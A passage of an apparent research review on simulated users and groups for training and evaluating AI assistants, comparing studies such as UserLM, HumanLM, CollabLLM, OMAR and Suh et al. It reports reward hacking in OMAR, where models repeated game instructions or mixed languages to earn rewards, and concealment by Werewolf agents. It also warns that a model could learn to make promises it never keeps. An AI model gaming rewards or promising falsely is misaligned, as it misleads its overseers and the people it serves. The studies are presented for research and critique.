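Bian and colleagues compare this pattern to social desirability bias, people's tendency to present themselves in ways that others approve of. A plausible cause in models is that developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. In two collections of such ratings, the preferred answers were more positive and closer in meaning to the prompt, though this evidence is only a correlation. The two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the others, and o3's sentiment didn't differ significantly from that of one of the human datasets.

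The comparison with people is weaker than CoCoEval's. The human chats came from pairs of paid crowdworkers, so the study has no data on real groups. For example, the small Llama model became more positive as groups grew beyond five people, but the study can't show whether real groups do the same. Debate questions also made up 30 of the 50 topics and produced the most similar messages, while the human pairs had no assigned debates. The world's workforce is a demanding standard for the roles because few real chat groups would match it, although the models' prompt did ask for ordinary people who follow "real social distribution patterns".

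Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their chats had no goals and little tension, so one might expect politeness. But CoCoEval shows that much of the smoothness remains even when participants have something to argue about.

### What a group loses without friction

People fix misunderstandings through repair, in which one person signals a problem with what somebody has just said and the speaker fixes it. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues studied 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found 2,053 attempts to start a repair, or one every 1.4 minutes. A listener can ask an open question ("Huh?"), ask about one detail ("Who?") or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("she had a boy?"). People tended to choose the most specific form they could, which leaves the speaker less to do.

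*Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* describes a hypothesis that people never understand a word in exactly the same way and build a shared understanding by repairing the differences as they go. In the trip chat, "Friday evening" might mean five o'clock to Petra and nine o'clock to Luis. If the simulated friends always understand each other, the assistant never has to notice such a difference before it books the train.

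*Repair*, an introduction to the subject, points out that more than two people can take part in a repair in a group. For example, Dana might ask what Petra meant, and Luis might answer. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes, so a realistic simulated group chat should leave some misunderstandings unresolved.

CoCoEval counts misunderstandings but not repairs, and may treat some repairs as faults. One of its examples of needless repetition is a person who hears "I will bring the documents" and asks, "So you will bring the documents, right?" This question has the same form as a repair in which the listener offers a guess for the speaker to confirm. Dingemanse and colleagues found that 48% of attempts to start a repair repeated at least part of what the other person had said.

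Persuasion also requires someone who resists. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with chats among three simulated participants, each generated separately. Participants first worked alone on a logic puzzle that asked which cards to turn over to test a rule, then discussed it. Discussion raised the average human score from 0.59 to 0.71, a gain of 0.12, while the simulated groups gained between 0.02 and 0.12, depending on the models.

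The simulated groups reached these similar results differently. They took 5 to 13 turns on average, compared with 28 for people. They followed the majority more often and settled on an answer earlier. When only one member had initially chosen a card, people almost always brought it up, but the simulated groups often never mentioned it.

Real groups weren't better at listening to a lone member who was right, though. When exactly one person started with the correct answer, 53% to 79% of the human groups ended with an average score below that person's, compared with 46% to 51% of the simulated groups. The human figures come from only 96 groups, but they suggest that a smooth simulation doesn't necessarily make a group look wiser than it is. The simulation mainly misrepresents how the group reached its result, which matters to anyone asking whether a different moderator or a longer discussion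 would have changed it.

Tak and colleagues used small models because a group of GPT-5 models got 98% of the answers right, which left almost nothing to discuss. Stronger models will probably make this problem worse unless developers can get them to make the mistakes people make.

A group without evasion may also form fewer coalitions. Suppose Petra proposes the spa hotel and Dana replies, "Maybe, let me check." CoCoEval's judge would probably mark this as unclear intent. Luis knows why Dana is hesitating, so he argues for the guesthouse, and Petra is outnumbered. In a simulation without evasion, Dana says that her limit is 150 euros, and Luis has no reason to take her side. None of these studies counted coalitions, so it's unclear how often simulations miss them.

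### When a smooth simulation is good enough

Missing friction matters most when the friction is what a developer wants to test. Fan and colleagues released their collection of meetings to help build software that detects when a discussion strays from its agenda. In the debates they recorded, people went off topic in 2.10 of every 30 turns. GPT-4.1's continuations of those debates had no off-topic turns, so they would be useless for testing whether the software detects them, though they would still work for checking that it can handle four speakers and a long transcript.

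A simulation can also be useful if experts challenge it. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), Li, Das and Shirado worked with a university's emergency team for about 16 months. They simulated a graduation ceremony in which 13,000 agents moved through the crowd and passed on messages during various emergencies. The results influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, but the team didn't use them as forecasts. Even the imperfect early versions helped, because they prompted the team to explain unwritten details about roles and relationships.

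Li and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios that the experts can check against reality. The experts can then supply the confusion and conflict that the simulated people lack. The risk would be much greater if the team used the number of simulated guests who stayed calm to decide how many volunteers to send.

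## Can simulated people be made more realistic?

Most of the simulated users described so far are assistant models prompted to act like someone else. Developers trained these models to be thorough, patient and agreeable, and a prompt only partly overrides that training. Researchers have tried changing the training, restricting what a simulated user may reveal, and borrowing theories of how conflicts unfold. These remedies work to a degree, but most also introduce new faults.

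### Training a model on the user's side

An assistant model normally learns to predict the assistant's messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM to predict the user's messages instead. They trained it on about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, after removing near-duplicates (one template appeared in 81,196 conversations).

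GPT-4o first summarised in general terms what each user wanted. A conversation with K user messages then became K + 1 training examples. Suppose Dana asks an assistant for trains, asks for a cheaper one and leaves. In the first example, the model being trained writes her opening message from the summary alone. In the second, it also sees the conversation so far and writes her follow-up. In the third, it produces a marker that ends the conversation. The summaries are kept vague because a model given every detail tends to copy it, and one given no summary is hard to steer towards a task.

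Naous and colleagues compared the version with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o playing a user. All the figures are out of 100.

| Test | People | UserLM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 |
| Overlap with the words of the summary (lower is better) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | – | 63.5 | 1.4 |
| An AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 90.2 | 80.2 | 3.3 |
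| Staying in the user's role | – | 94.0 | 38.9 |
| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests another | – | 94.7 | 71.0 |

To test whether a simulated user stays in role, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually answered, even though the user wasn't supposed to know the answer.

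GPT-4o also did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at ending conversations, staying in role and keeping to its goal. Naous and colleagues' conclusion that better assistants make worse simulated users is too strong, since they tested only a handful of models and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on the other three tests. But it's reasonable to think that the roles conflict, since a user should insist on what they want and an assistant should adapt. Starting from a model already trained as an assistant also made UserLM sound less human (57 on the AI detector, compared with 80), although it kept to its goal slightly better.

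The choice of simulated user greatly affected an assistant's score. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and coding tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real people attempted the tasks. Some of the drop may come from UserLM's faults. It revealed about 76% of the task information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and more often added requirements that were not in the task, such as naming a function "rabbit".

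UserLM also needed help to get through these tasks. The researchers stopped it from starting messages with "I", "You" or "Here", rejected messages of more than 25 words, and discarded exact repetitions. They also prevented it from ending conversations, which had been one of its main strengths.

Customer-service tests are harder still, because the simulated user has to follow detailed instructions like Mei's. The agent in the Carnegie Mellon study did worse with UserLM and other specialised simulators than with real people, and the researchers blamed the simulators' poor instruction-following. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a successor, UserLM-2.0, whose training summaries contain an overall goal and a numbered list of specific ones. It starts from a model already trained as an assistant. If the earlier comparison carries over, this should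 help it stay on task but make it harder to produce natural-sounding messages.

### Modelling what lies behind a message

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to imitate a person's wording often picked up their emojis but took the opposite side of an argument from them. The paper's method trains a model both to write the user's reply and to describe the user's belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and manner of communicating. For example, when Petra proposes the spa hotel, Dana's stance might be "against it", her emotion "embarrassed about money" and her manner "indirect".

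During training, an LLM judge compares each description with what the real person wrote and gives it a score from 0 to 1, which is the reward. The judge also scores complete replies, but that score alone wouldn't identify what to fix, because a reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion might score the same as one with the right emotion and the wrong stance. The judge scores several attempts side by side because it might otherwise give a vague description a perfect score.

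Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, emails and other writing by real people. Its replies scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with what the person had actually written. The same base model, trained to reason but rewarded only for complete replies, scored 10.4. The method helps, but predicting what a particular person will say remains very hard. In conversations with an assistant, the setting that matters most for testing, HumanLM scored 6.1, the best alternative 5.8 and UserLM 2.5.

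In a separate study, 111 people answered a few questions about themselves, wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of their reply. They rated HumanLM's version the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. The advantage is modest and concerns a single reply rather than a conversation. The training also relies on a judge's interpretation of what people felt, because nobody asked the original writers. *UserLM-R1* (2026) similarly has a simulated user reason about its decisions and changes of state.

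### Reacting to an unfamiliar assistant

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) is a Google dataset of more than 4,000 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes by chatting with an assistant. Afterwards, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how satisfied and frustrated they had been at each turn, and how likely they were to buy. Without telling them, the researchers randomly sent each shopping request to either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and searched poorly.

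The bad assistant can be used to test whether a simulated user can react to something new. In a post also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe training a simulator only on conversations with the good assistant, then having it talk to the bad one. If the simulator has learned how people react, its frustration should rise roughly as real users' did, but if it has only learned what pleasant shopping conversations look like, it will stay pleasant. This matters because developers mostly use simulators to try out assistants that no customer has used yet.

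The team compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt, another received similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each had 300 conversations with the good assistant and 300 with the bad one. The prompted simulator stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two showed noticeably more frustration and rejected more of its suggestions, even though their human examples came only from conversations with the good assistant.

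I find this more persuasive than a high score for style, because the simulators had to do something they hadn't been shown. But the test covered only one bad assistant in one kind of shop. The good assistant presumably annoyed some customers too, so the simulators may have seen some frustration in their examples. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), which collected more conversations in the same way, adds that participants had to pretend to be shopping for themselves, so they too may have been more patient than real customers.

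Although the simulated people's reactions improved, a classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones still recognised nearly all the simulated ones. Even the fine-tuned simulator was recognisable by its perfect grammar and predictable turn-taking.

### Making the assistant earn an answer

Some tests are too easy if the simulated user tells the assistant everything. For example, a companion chatbot tested on whether it can gain someone's trust can do well just by asking a lot of questions. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) introduced the disclosure gate, which makes what the simulated user reveals depend on how the chatbot behaves. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gave the full rules a month later.

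One simulated user is a woman who is getting married next year and is frightened of marriage. Her persona lists things she might say at three depths. She will readily explain how she chose her fiancé. The next level holds her belief that the burdens of having children fall unfairly on women, and the deepest holds her fear of losing control of her life. She doesn't want to hear that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it. In the published example, a chatbot calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that she and her fiancé will be very happy. She answers only "mm," although this is the warmest of the three sample replies.

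To create training conversations, a program kept a trust level from 0 to 4 and updated it after each of the chatbot's replies. These are the main rules:

| The chatbot's reply | New trust level |
|---|---|
| Accurately names what she feels | 2, if it was lower |
| Keeps showing that it understands | 3, if it was 2 |
| Responds well to a feeling she has shared | 4, if it was 3 |
| Is bland | 1, if it was higher |
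| Judges her or says what she doesn't want to hear | One level lower |

At levels 0 and 1 she may share only surface facts. She may also share feelings at levels 2 and 3, and her deepest fears at level 4, but she never has to share any of them. If the chatbot lectures her at level 4, she drops to level 3 and becomes guarded about the subject. A bland reply at level 4 drops her to level 1 but doesn't make her guarded. It seems odd that a bland reply should lower her trust more than a lecture does.

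The simulator couldn't learn this behaviour from real conversations, because the chatbot was rated as good in only 2.28% of the rated conversations. The team therefore generated conversations in which the same persona talked to better and worse chatbots, and trained the simulator on a mixture of these and real conversations. The trained simulator no longer needs the program to track its trust level.

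The researchers measured whether it had learned the gate by scoring each persona +1 for sharing feelings with a good chatbot but not with a bad one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.61 after training on generated conversations alone, 0.52 after training on both generated and real ones, and 0.08 after training on real ones alone. So the gate comes almost entirely from the researchers' theory, not from the behaviour of real users.

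The evidence that people work this way is mixed. In real conversations, people tended to share deeper material after the chatbot had met the conditions for it. But how often the chatbot's replies advanced the gate didn't reliably predict how much people revealed. That link looked strong at first, with a coefficient of 0.49, but it fell to 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero, when the LLM judge assessed the user and the chatbot separately. The gate is so far better understood as a deliberate obstacle for testing than as a model of how people come to trust a chatbot.

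The trained simulator also writes unusually short messages. In Chinese, 53.5% of its messages had eight characters or fewer, compared with 27.1% of real people's. The researchers suspect that the simulator needed a further stage of training, in which a model learns which of several possible messages is better. They don't attribute the short messages to the gate. When five members of the project team compared a real message with a simulated one, they mistook the simulated one for the real one 37.8% of the time. A perfect imitation would have reached 50%.

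Simpler rules may be enough for practical tasks. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), a simulated user with a coding problem knows the full specification but answers only the question the assistant asks. A simulated user who wants a text written gives only the minimum fact needed. A developer could give Dana a similar rule, so she mentions her 150 euros only if the assistant asks about budgets without singling her out.

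### Timing an argument between two people

A simulated group needs friction between its members, but it is hard to get the right amount by prompting. When Kamoi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to include realistic friction, it added far too much or almost none, and fine-tuning on real meetings made it repetitive. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated couple for therapists to practise on, in which a separate controller sets when conflict rises and falls.

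Alex criticises and makes demands, while Jordan becomes defensive or silent. Psychologists call this the demand–withdraw pattern, and each partner's behaviour makes the other's worse. The session has six stages: greeting, raising a problem, escalation, de-escalation, enactment (in which one partner tells the other how they feel, with less blame) and wrap-up. After each message from the therapist, the controller reads the recent conversation and chooses the stage, which determines the instructions Alex and Jordan receive. The couple can also return to an earlier stage.

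While they are raising a problem or escalating, a phrase such as "you always" can start a direct argument between the two. Unless the therapist interrupts, the argument lasts three turns if they were raising a problem and five if they were escalating. The researchers based the stages on the research literature and interviews with two therapists, then checked them against transcripts of seven real sessions, five of which included escalation.

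Twenty-one licensed therapists spent 15 minutes with this couple and 15 minutes with a baseline version, without knowing which was which. The baseline prompts gave each partner only a name, a role and the scenario. The therapists rated the staged couple at 4.16 out of 5 for overall realism and the baseline at 2.71. They also expected the staged couple to be more effective for training beginners (3.95 against 2.62). The difference in realism was largest when the couple raised problems, escalated and calmed down.

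These are large differences, and experienced therapists are well placed to judge. But the baseline couple had no instructions about who should demand and who should withdraw, so some of the improvement may come from better character descriptions rather than the controller. The study also didn't compare the simulated sessions with real ones or test whether trainees learned more.

The added structure made the simulated couple slightly less consistent. An LLM judge found that 87.9% of the staged couple's turns were consistent with what the speaker had said before, compared with 93.7% for the baseline. Because the arguments in a pilot study went on too long, the team also added a rule that the couple starts to calm down after the therapist has tried twice to steer the conversation. If the controller doesn't check how good those attempts were, a trainee could learn that any two attempts will calm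 a couple down.

The approach could work for other groups, but each needs its own theory. Friends arguing about a hotel don't go through the stages of a therapy session, and Luis is more likely to change the subject than to arrange an enactment.

### What a realism score measures

Comparing these remedies requires a way to measure realism. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how human a simulated user's messages sound, regardless of whether the assistant completes the task. It starts with 795 real conversations from four collections. A model summarises what each real user wanted and how they behaved, and the simulated user has a new conversation based on that summary. As *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) points out, the benchmark doesn't replay any of the original messages. But the assistant sees the original conversation and keeps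 the new one on the same course.

An LLM judge rates how similar the simulated user is to the real one, picks which of the two sounds more human, and checks the simulated user's messages against a list of criteria. Separate measures count how varied the vocabulary is, for example by calculating the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words. The benchmark expresses the result as

z = (m − μ) / σ,

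where m is the simulated user's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for people. A z of 0 matches the human average, so a user with too rich a vocabulary is also unrealistic.

A simulated user can sound more human without behaving more like a particular person. In one experiment, GPT-4o played users in a collection of conversations about clarifying questions. Replacing the summary it was given with a topic of three to eight words raised its win rate against the real user in the judge's comparisons from 42% to 59%, but slightly lowered its similarity to the real user, from 0.228 to 0.219. With less information, GPT-4o wrote more natural messages but matched what the user had wanted less closely.

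The scores also depend on the judge. When GPT-4o played the users in another collection, the similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges. Hathidara and colleagues recommend using several judges.

MirrorBench keeps the assistant to the course of the original conversation, so it can't show where a simulated user would have taken the conversation or how that user would have handled a much worse assistant. Hathidara and colleagues add that their vocabulary measures don't capture how users repair misunderstandings, take the initiative or stay consistent over a long conversation.

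### Covering the whole range of users

MirrorBench averages scores for individual conversations, so it doesn't check whether simulated users vary as much as real ones. Mehri and colleagues tested this with the 500 behavioural groups described earlier. Besides the overall divergence, they calculated

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)),

where P(c) and Q(c) are again the shares of real and simulated users in each group. This number is high when the simulator misses things that real users often do. Swapping P and Q gives a number that is high when the simulator does things that real users rarely do. Suppose half of real users are curt and half are chatty, but only 10% of simulated users are curt. The first number is 0.51 and the second 0.37, because the main fault is that curt users are missing.

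On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's two numbers were nearly equal (0.260 and 0.256), so it missed behaviours about as much as it invented them. It was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting solutions. It missed terse users who gave orders, and it invented users who showed enthusiasm, gave thanks and used formal greetings.

Specialised training had mixed results. UserLM was the closest of all 24 simulators to real users on writing tasks, with an overall divergence of 0.411, but it had been trained on WildChat, the source of the test conversations. A version of HumanLM trained on Reddit opinions matched the far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding (0.247 against 0.246) but did worse on writing (0.531 against 0.466).

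A developer can also combine simulators by choosing at random which model plays each user. Using both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from real users on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028, so the combination closed about 9% of the remaining gap. Adding a model helps only if it behaves differently from the first, and 30% of the pairs of simulators diverged from each other by less than 0.10. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses the same measure to check whether simulators built from representations of real users preserve the variety among those users.

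Coverage depends on which real users the developer compares the simulated ones against. Mehri and colleagues used people who had chatted with ChatGPT in English about code and writing. Simulated users that matched this group perfectly could still leave out most of the customers who phone an airline.

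## Does training with simulated people help an assistant serve real ones?

In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues built a venue-finding system and trained it only on simulated callers. It found a correct venue for real people in about 90% of conversations. But its task was narrower than those of current assistants, which help people write, plan and negotiate, and developers usually use another language model to score the results. An assistant can therefore earn higher scores in training without becoming more useful, and only some studies have tested with real people whether this happens.

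### Training a whole group at once

In self-play, copies of one model talk to each other, and the model learns from the result. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, extended this to group conversations with a method called OMAR. One set of weights, θ, plays all n participants, and each participant i has a role prompt pᵢ with a persona and a goal. At turn t, the model reads the shared conversation cᵗ and writes a message for each participant:

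yᵢᵗ = f_θ(cᵗ, pᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

The program then appends all n messages to the history, which everyone reads at the next turn:

cᵗ⁺¹ = cᵗ ⊕ {y₁ᵗ, …, yₙᵗ}.

Suppose Petra has just proposed a spa hotel in the trip chat. The program calls the model three times with the same history. With Dana's role prompt, which includes her 150 euros and her lost job, the model writes, "Is there anything simpler nearby?" With Luis's, it writes, "I'd be happy with a guesthouse." With Petra's, it writes, "And it has a sauna!" Petra seems to ignore her friends because the model wrote the three messages in parallel, each without the other two in the history. At the next turn, all three are in the history, so Petra can react to the objections.

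The chat ends when the friends agree, one of them leaves, or they run out of turns. Each friend then gets a single reward. A developer could base Dana's reward on whether she can afford the plan and Petra's on how comfortable it is.

The next step is to decide which messages to make more likely. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model answers the same prompt several times. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. OMAR also uses GRPO's method of writing several answers in parallel, but its answers come from different simulated people in one chat. Comparing their rewards would make no sense, because Dana's messages could be marked down just because Petra got more of what she wanted.

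Jiang and colleagues therefore use an older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A component called the critic predicts the reward to come, and the advantage A measures how much better things went than predicted. For each token, PPO tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps its first argument between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change the model a lot in one update.

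A single reward at the end of a long chat gives very noisy estimates of the advantage, A, for individual tokens, so OMAR calculates A in two stages. It first treats each message as one step and passes the final reward back from message to message. It then treats each message's advantage as a reward at the end of that message and spreads it over the message's tokens. Suppose Dana's reward is 1 after three turns, the critic predicts zero throughout, and credit is multiplied by 0.9 for each turn back. Her last message gets an advantage of 1, the one before it 0.9 and the first 0.81. The friends' messages all update the same weights.

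Jiang and colleagues tried OMAR in two environments. The first was SOTOPIA, whose scenarios usually have only two characters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,200 scenarios, with GPT-5 scoring each character on the seven SOTOPIA dimensions. Because one character's gain is often the other's loss, they tested the trained model by pairing it with the untrained one in 100 conversations. The trained model did moderately better on the dimensions used in training, and its lead was larger on some that weren't, such as seeking compromise. GPT-5 also scored the test, so part of the lead may reflect what GPT-5 tends to score highly.

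In one simulated conversation, a character who wants fried chicken tells a friend who is trying to eat healthily, "I promise we'll go to a salad bar together tomorrow". Jiang and colleagues count this as a sign of social intelligence. But the simulation ends before the character has to keep the promise. A model trained this way could learn to promise too freely, because it never gets complaints about broken promises.

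The second environment is the party game Werewolf, played in groups of six or nine. A few secret werewolves try to get the villagers voted out, while the villagers try to identify them. The reward was 1 for the winning side and 0 for the losing side, reduced for players eliminated early. With the trained 4-billion-parameter model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Concealment was therefore associated with survival, but because both figures come from the trained model, they don't show that training taught it to conceal.

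Reward hacking, or raising the training score without doing what the score was meant to measure, was a serious problem. One side always wins at Werewolf, so even nonsense can earn a reward. The models repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages. Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on good conversations, including games between human experts, and stopped training when too many messages went wrong. They also had GPT-5 check every message, and set the turn's reward to zero if the message failed. Training produced little of value without these measures.

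OMAR also leaves out some of the difficulties of group conversation. Everyone speaks at every turn, so the model never learns when to stay quiet, and there is no private channel in which Luis could make his promise to Dana. Jiang and colleagues report no test with people.

### Giving credit to single messages

A year earlier, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in SOTOPIA without relying on one reward at the end. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and decides how much each message contributed. The reward for message aₜ is

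rₜ = G · credit(aₜ, τ),

where G is the character's final goal score, τ is the whole conversation, and the credit lies between 0 and 1. Suppose Luis scores 9 out of 10, and GPT-4o gives 0.8 to his suggestion of a guesthouse and 0.1 to a joke. Their rewards are 7.2 and 0.9. GPT-4o does the same for two other dimensions, how well the message maintained the relationship and how much the character found out. The program rescales all three and averages them.

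During training, nobody knows how the conversation will end, so Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the rewards from the conversation so far. They used its predictions to train the model that talks.

Reinforcement learning helped only when GPT-4o saw the whole conversation before judging how much each message had contributed to the result. On a set of hard scenarios, a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76 for reaching its goals, and reinforcement learning with these judgments raised the score to 7.81. When GPT-4o saw only the preceding messages, the score was 6.69, no improvement over imitation alone. When every message received the full final score, the model's score fell to 5.61.

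That last result doesn't necessarily count against OMAR, which also starts from one final score but has a critic that gives it another way to separate good messages from bad ones. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, OMAR's model did better against the untrained opponent than Yu and colleagues' model. The test favoured OMAR, though, because GPT-5 was the judge and had also supplied OMAR's rewards, while the other model had learned from GPT-4o.

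Yu and colleagues checked for reward hacking by changing the conversation partner and the judge, and the gains persisted across five partners and five judges, all of them language models. Human raters ranked the training methods in the same order as GPT-4o did, but they saw much less benefit from rewarding all three dimensions instead of just the goal. That change raised the score from GPT-4o from 7.21 to 7.81, but the score from human raters only from 5.80 to 5.89. Most of the improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-4o's scoring. The human raters scored simulated conversations, so the study doesn't show how the model would do with a person.

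### Assistants trained on role-played users

The characters in SOTOPIA pursue their own goals, whereas an assistant has to find out what somebody else wants. Ordinary training discourages this because it scores each reply on its own, and a complete answer based on a guess usually looks better than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored a reply by the conversation it leads to:

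MR(mⱼ) = E[R*(conversation | g)].

Here mⱼ is the assistant's reply at turn j, and g is the user's goal, which the assistant can't see. E is the average over possible continuations. A language model that role-plays the user supplies these continuations, and the researchers recommend looking about two turns ahead to limit the cost. The score for a conversation is

R* = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity.

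The middle term penalises long conversations, with λ setting how strongly, and an LLM judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, without checking whether the user wants that. The simulated user objects, but the final version is still wrong. The trained assistant first asks what the user wants, and its code passes every test. A reward for immediate task success would give both opening replies zero, since one contains faulty code and the other contains none. Adding points for efficiency and interactivity puts the question slightly ahead, and taking later turns into account puts it much further ahead.

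Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In tests with simulated users, its accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, and the share of coding tests it passed rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. Without this training, the model scored 12.5% and 11.0% when prompted to ask questions. Its interactivity on writing tasks, as rated by an LLM judge, rose much more, from 46 to 92 out of 100.

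The team then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. People who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained one. They rated their document 9 or more out of 10 in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3%. This is good evidence that practice with role-played users can help real ones. However, everyone had to stay for at least eight turns, even if they only wanted a quick draft, and this suits an assistant that asks questions.

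The trained assistant also asked too many questions. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it gave direct answers to only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training to several kinds of task. It has eight environments, including travel booking, τ-bench's customer service, persuasion and guessing games, with three kept for testing only. A training run needs about four million replies from simulated users, so the team used an open 32-billion-parameter model to simulate users in training and GPT-4o in testing.

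The best way of scoring a conversation rewarded early progress:

R = Σ γ^(j−1) · rⱼ.

With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 counts as 0.8 at turn 2 but only 0.33 at turn 6. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this discount averaged 0.565 across the environments, compared with 0.508 when trained on the plain sum of rewards. The models usually scored even higher when GPT-4o played the user in training as well as in the test. Qian and colleagues think this is because the interaction patterns matched, which suggests that part of the score reflects familiarity with one simulated user.

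Five doctoral students then took over the user's part in two of the games. In one, the model has to guess what the user is thinking of. The 8-billion-parameter model guessed correctly in 78% of games with the students and 56% of games with GPT-4o as the user. The students were only supposed to judge the model's questions and guesses, but they sometimes gave hints, such as that an event was in the past, "but not that far". GPT-4o answered only "yes", "no" or "maybe", so the higher score with the students is mainly due to their hints. The students didn't play with an untrained model, so the test can't show whether the training helped.

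### Role-played users and users learned from real chats

CollabLLM and UserRL both used role-played users, so neither can show whether more realistic ones would have produced better assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant and changing only the simulated user.

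All the simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was role-played using essentially CollabLLM's prompt. A second started with a real person's first message and role-played the rest. A third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the users' side of real ChatGPT conversations, much as Naous and colleagues had built UserLM.

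Each conversation had up to five messages from the user. Two LLM judges then gave it a score from 0 to 10, which served as the reward. The judges had access to the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer.

The team tested the assistants on WildBench, a collection of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. Each request comes with a checklist averaging about 11 items, and three LLM judges not used in training decided which items a reply satisfied. The assistants also talked to an unfamiliar simulated user, which the researchers had fine-tuned on later conversations with different versions of ChatGPT. The judges used in training scored these conversations, and their scores are given here out of 100.

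| Training | WildBench items satisfied | WildBench wins against the untrained assistant | Score with the unfamiliar user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | 61.1 |
| Role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-played user, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Learned user | 61.5% | 68.4% | 82.8 |
| Real chats, no simulated user | 61.0% | 67.9% | 80.9 |

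The assistant trained with the learned user scored 7.9 points higher on WildBench than the one trained with the simplest role-played user. Starting from a real first message accounts for 3.0 of those points, and personas account for another 1.1. A developer who has real opening messages but can't fine-tune a simulator can therefore get about half of the benefit by combining those messages with personas.

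The assistants trained on role-played users looked good as long as they were tested with the same kind of user. When tested with the simplest role-played user, the assistant trained on that user scored 88.5 and the one trained on the learned user scored 88.7. When both were tested with the learned user, the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulator used to train it would miss this difference.

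Next, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two anonymous assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. For at least five turns, they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. They preferred the assistant trained on the learned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained on the simplest role-played user 57.3% of the time. Both results are statistically significant. They preferred the assistant trained on the role-played user to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

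Participants often described replies from the assistant trained on the learned user as more personal and attentive, though some found them too long. On WildBench, that assistant's lead over the one trained on the simplest role-played user was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. The training seems to improve how an assistant works with people rather than how well it solves problems.

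Using a larger model to simulate the user improved the trained assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned on real users' messages. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the assistants scored 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% on WildBench. When the simulator was instead prompted to role-play personas, switching to a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the assistant's score from 57.7% to 59.2%, which wasn't significant. A larger model imitates real users' messages better after fine-tuning, whereas a more capable role-player may only write more fluently.

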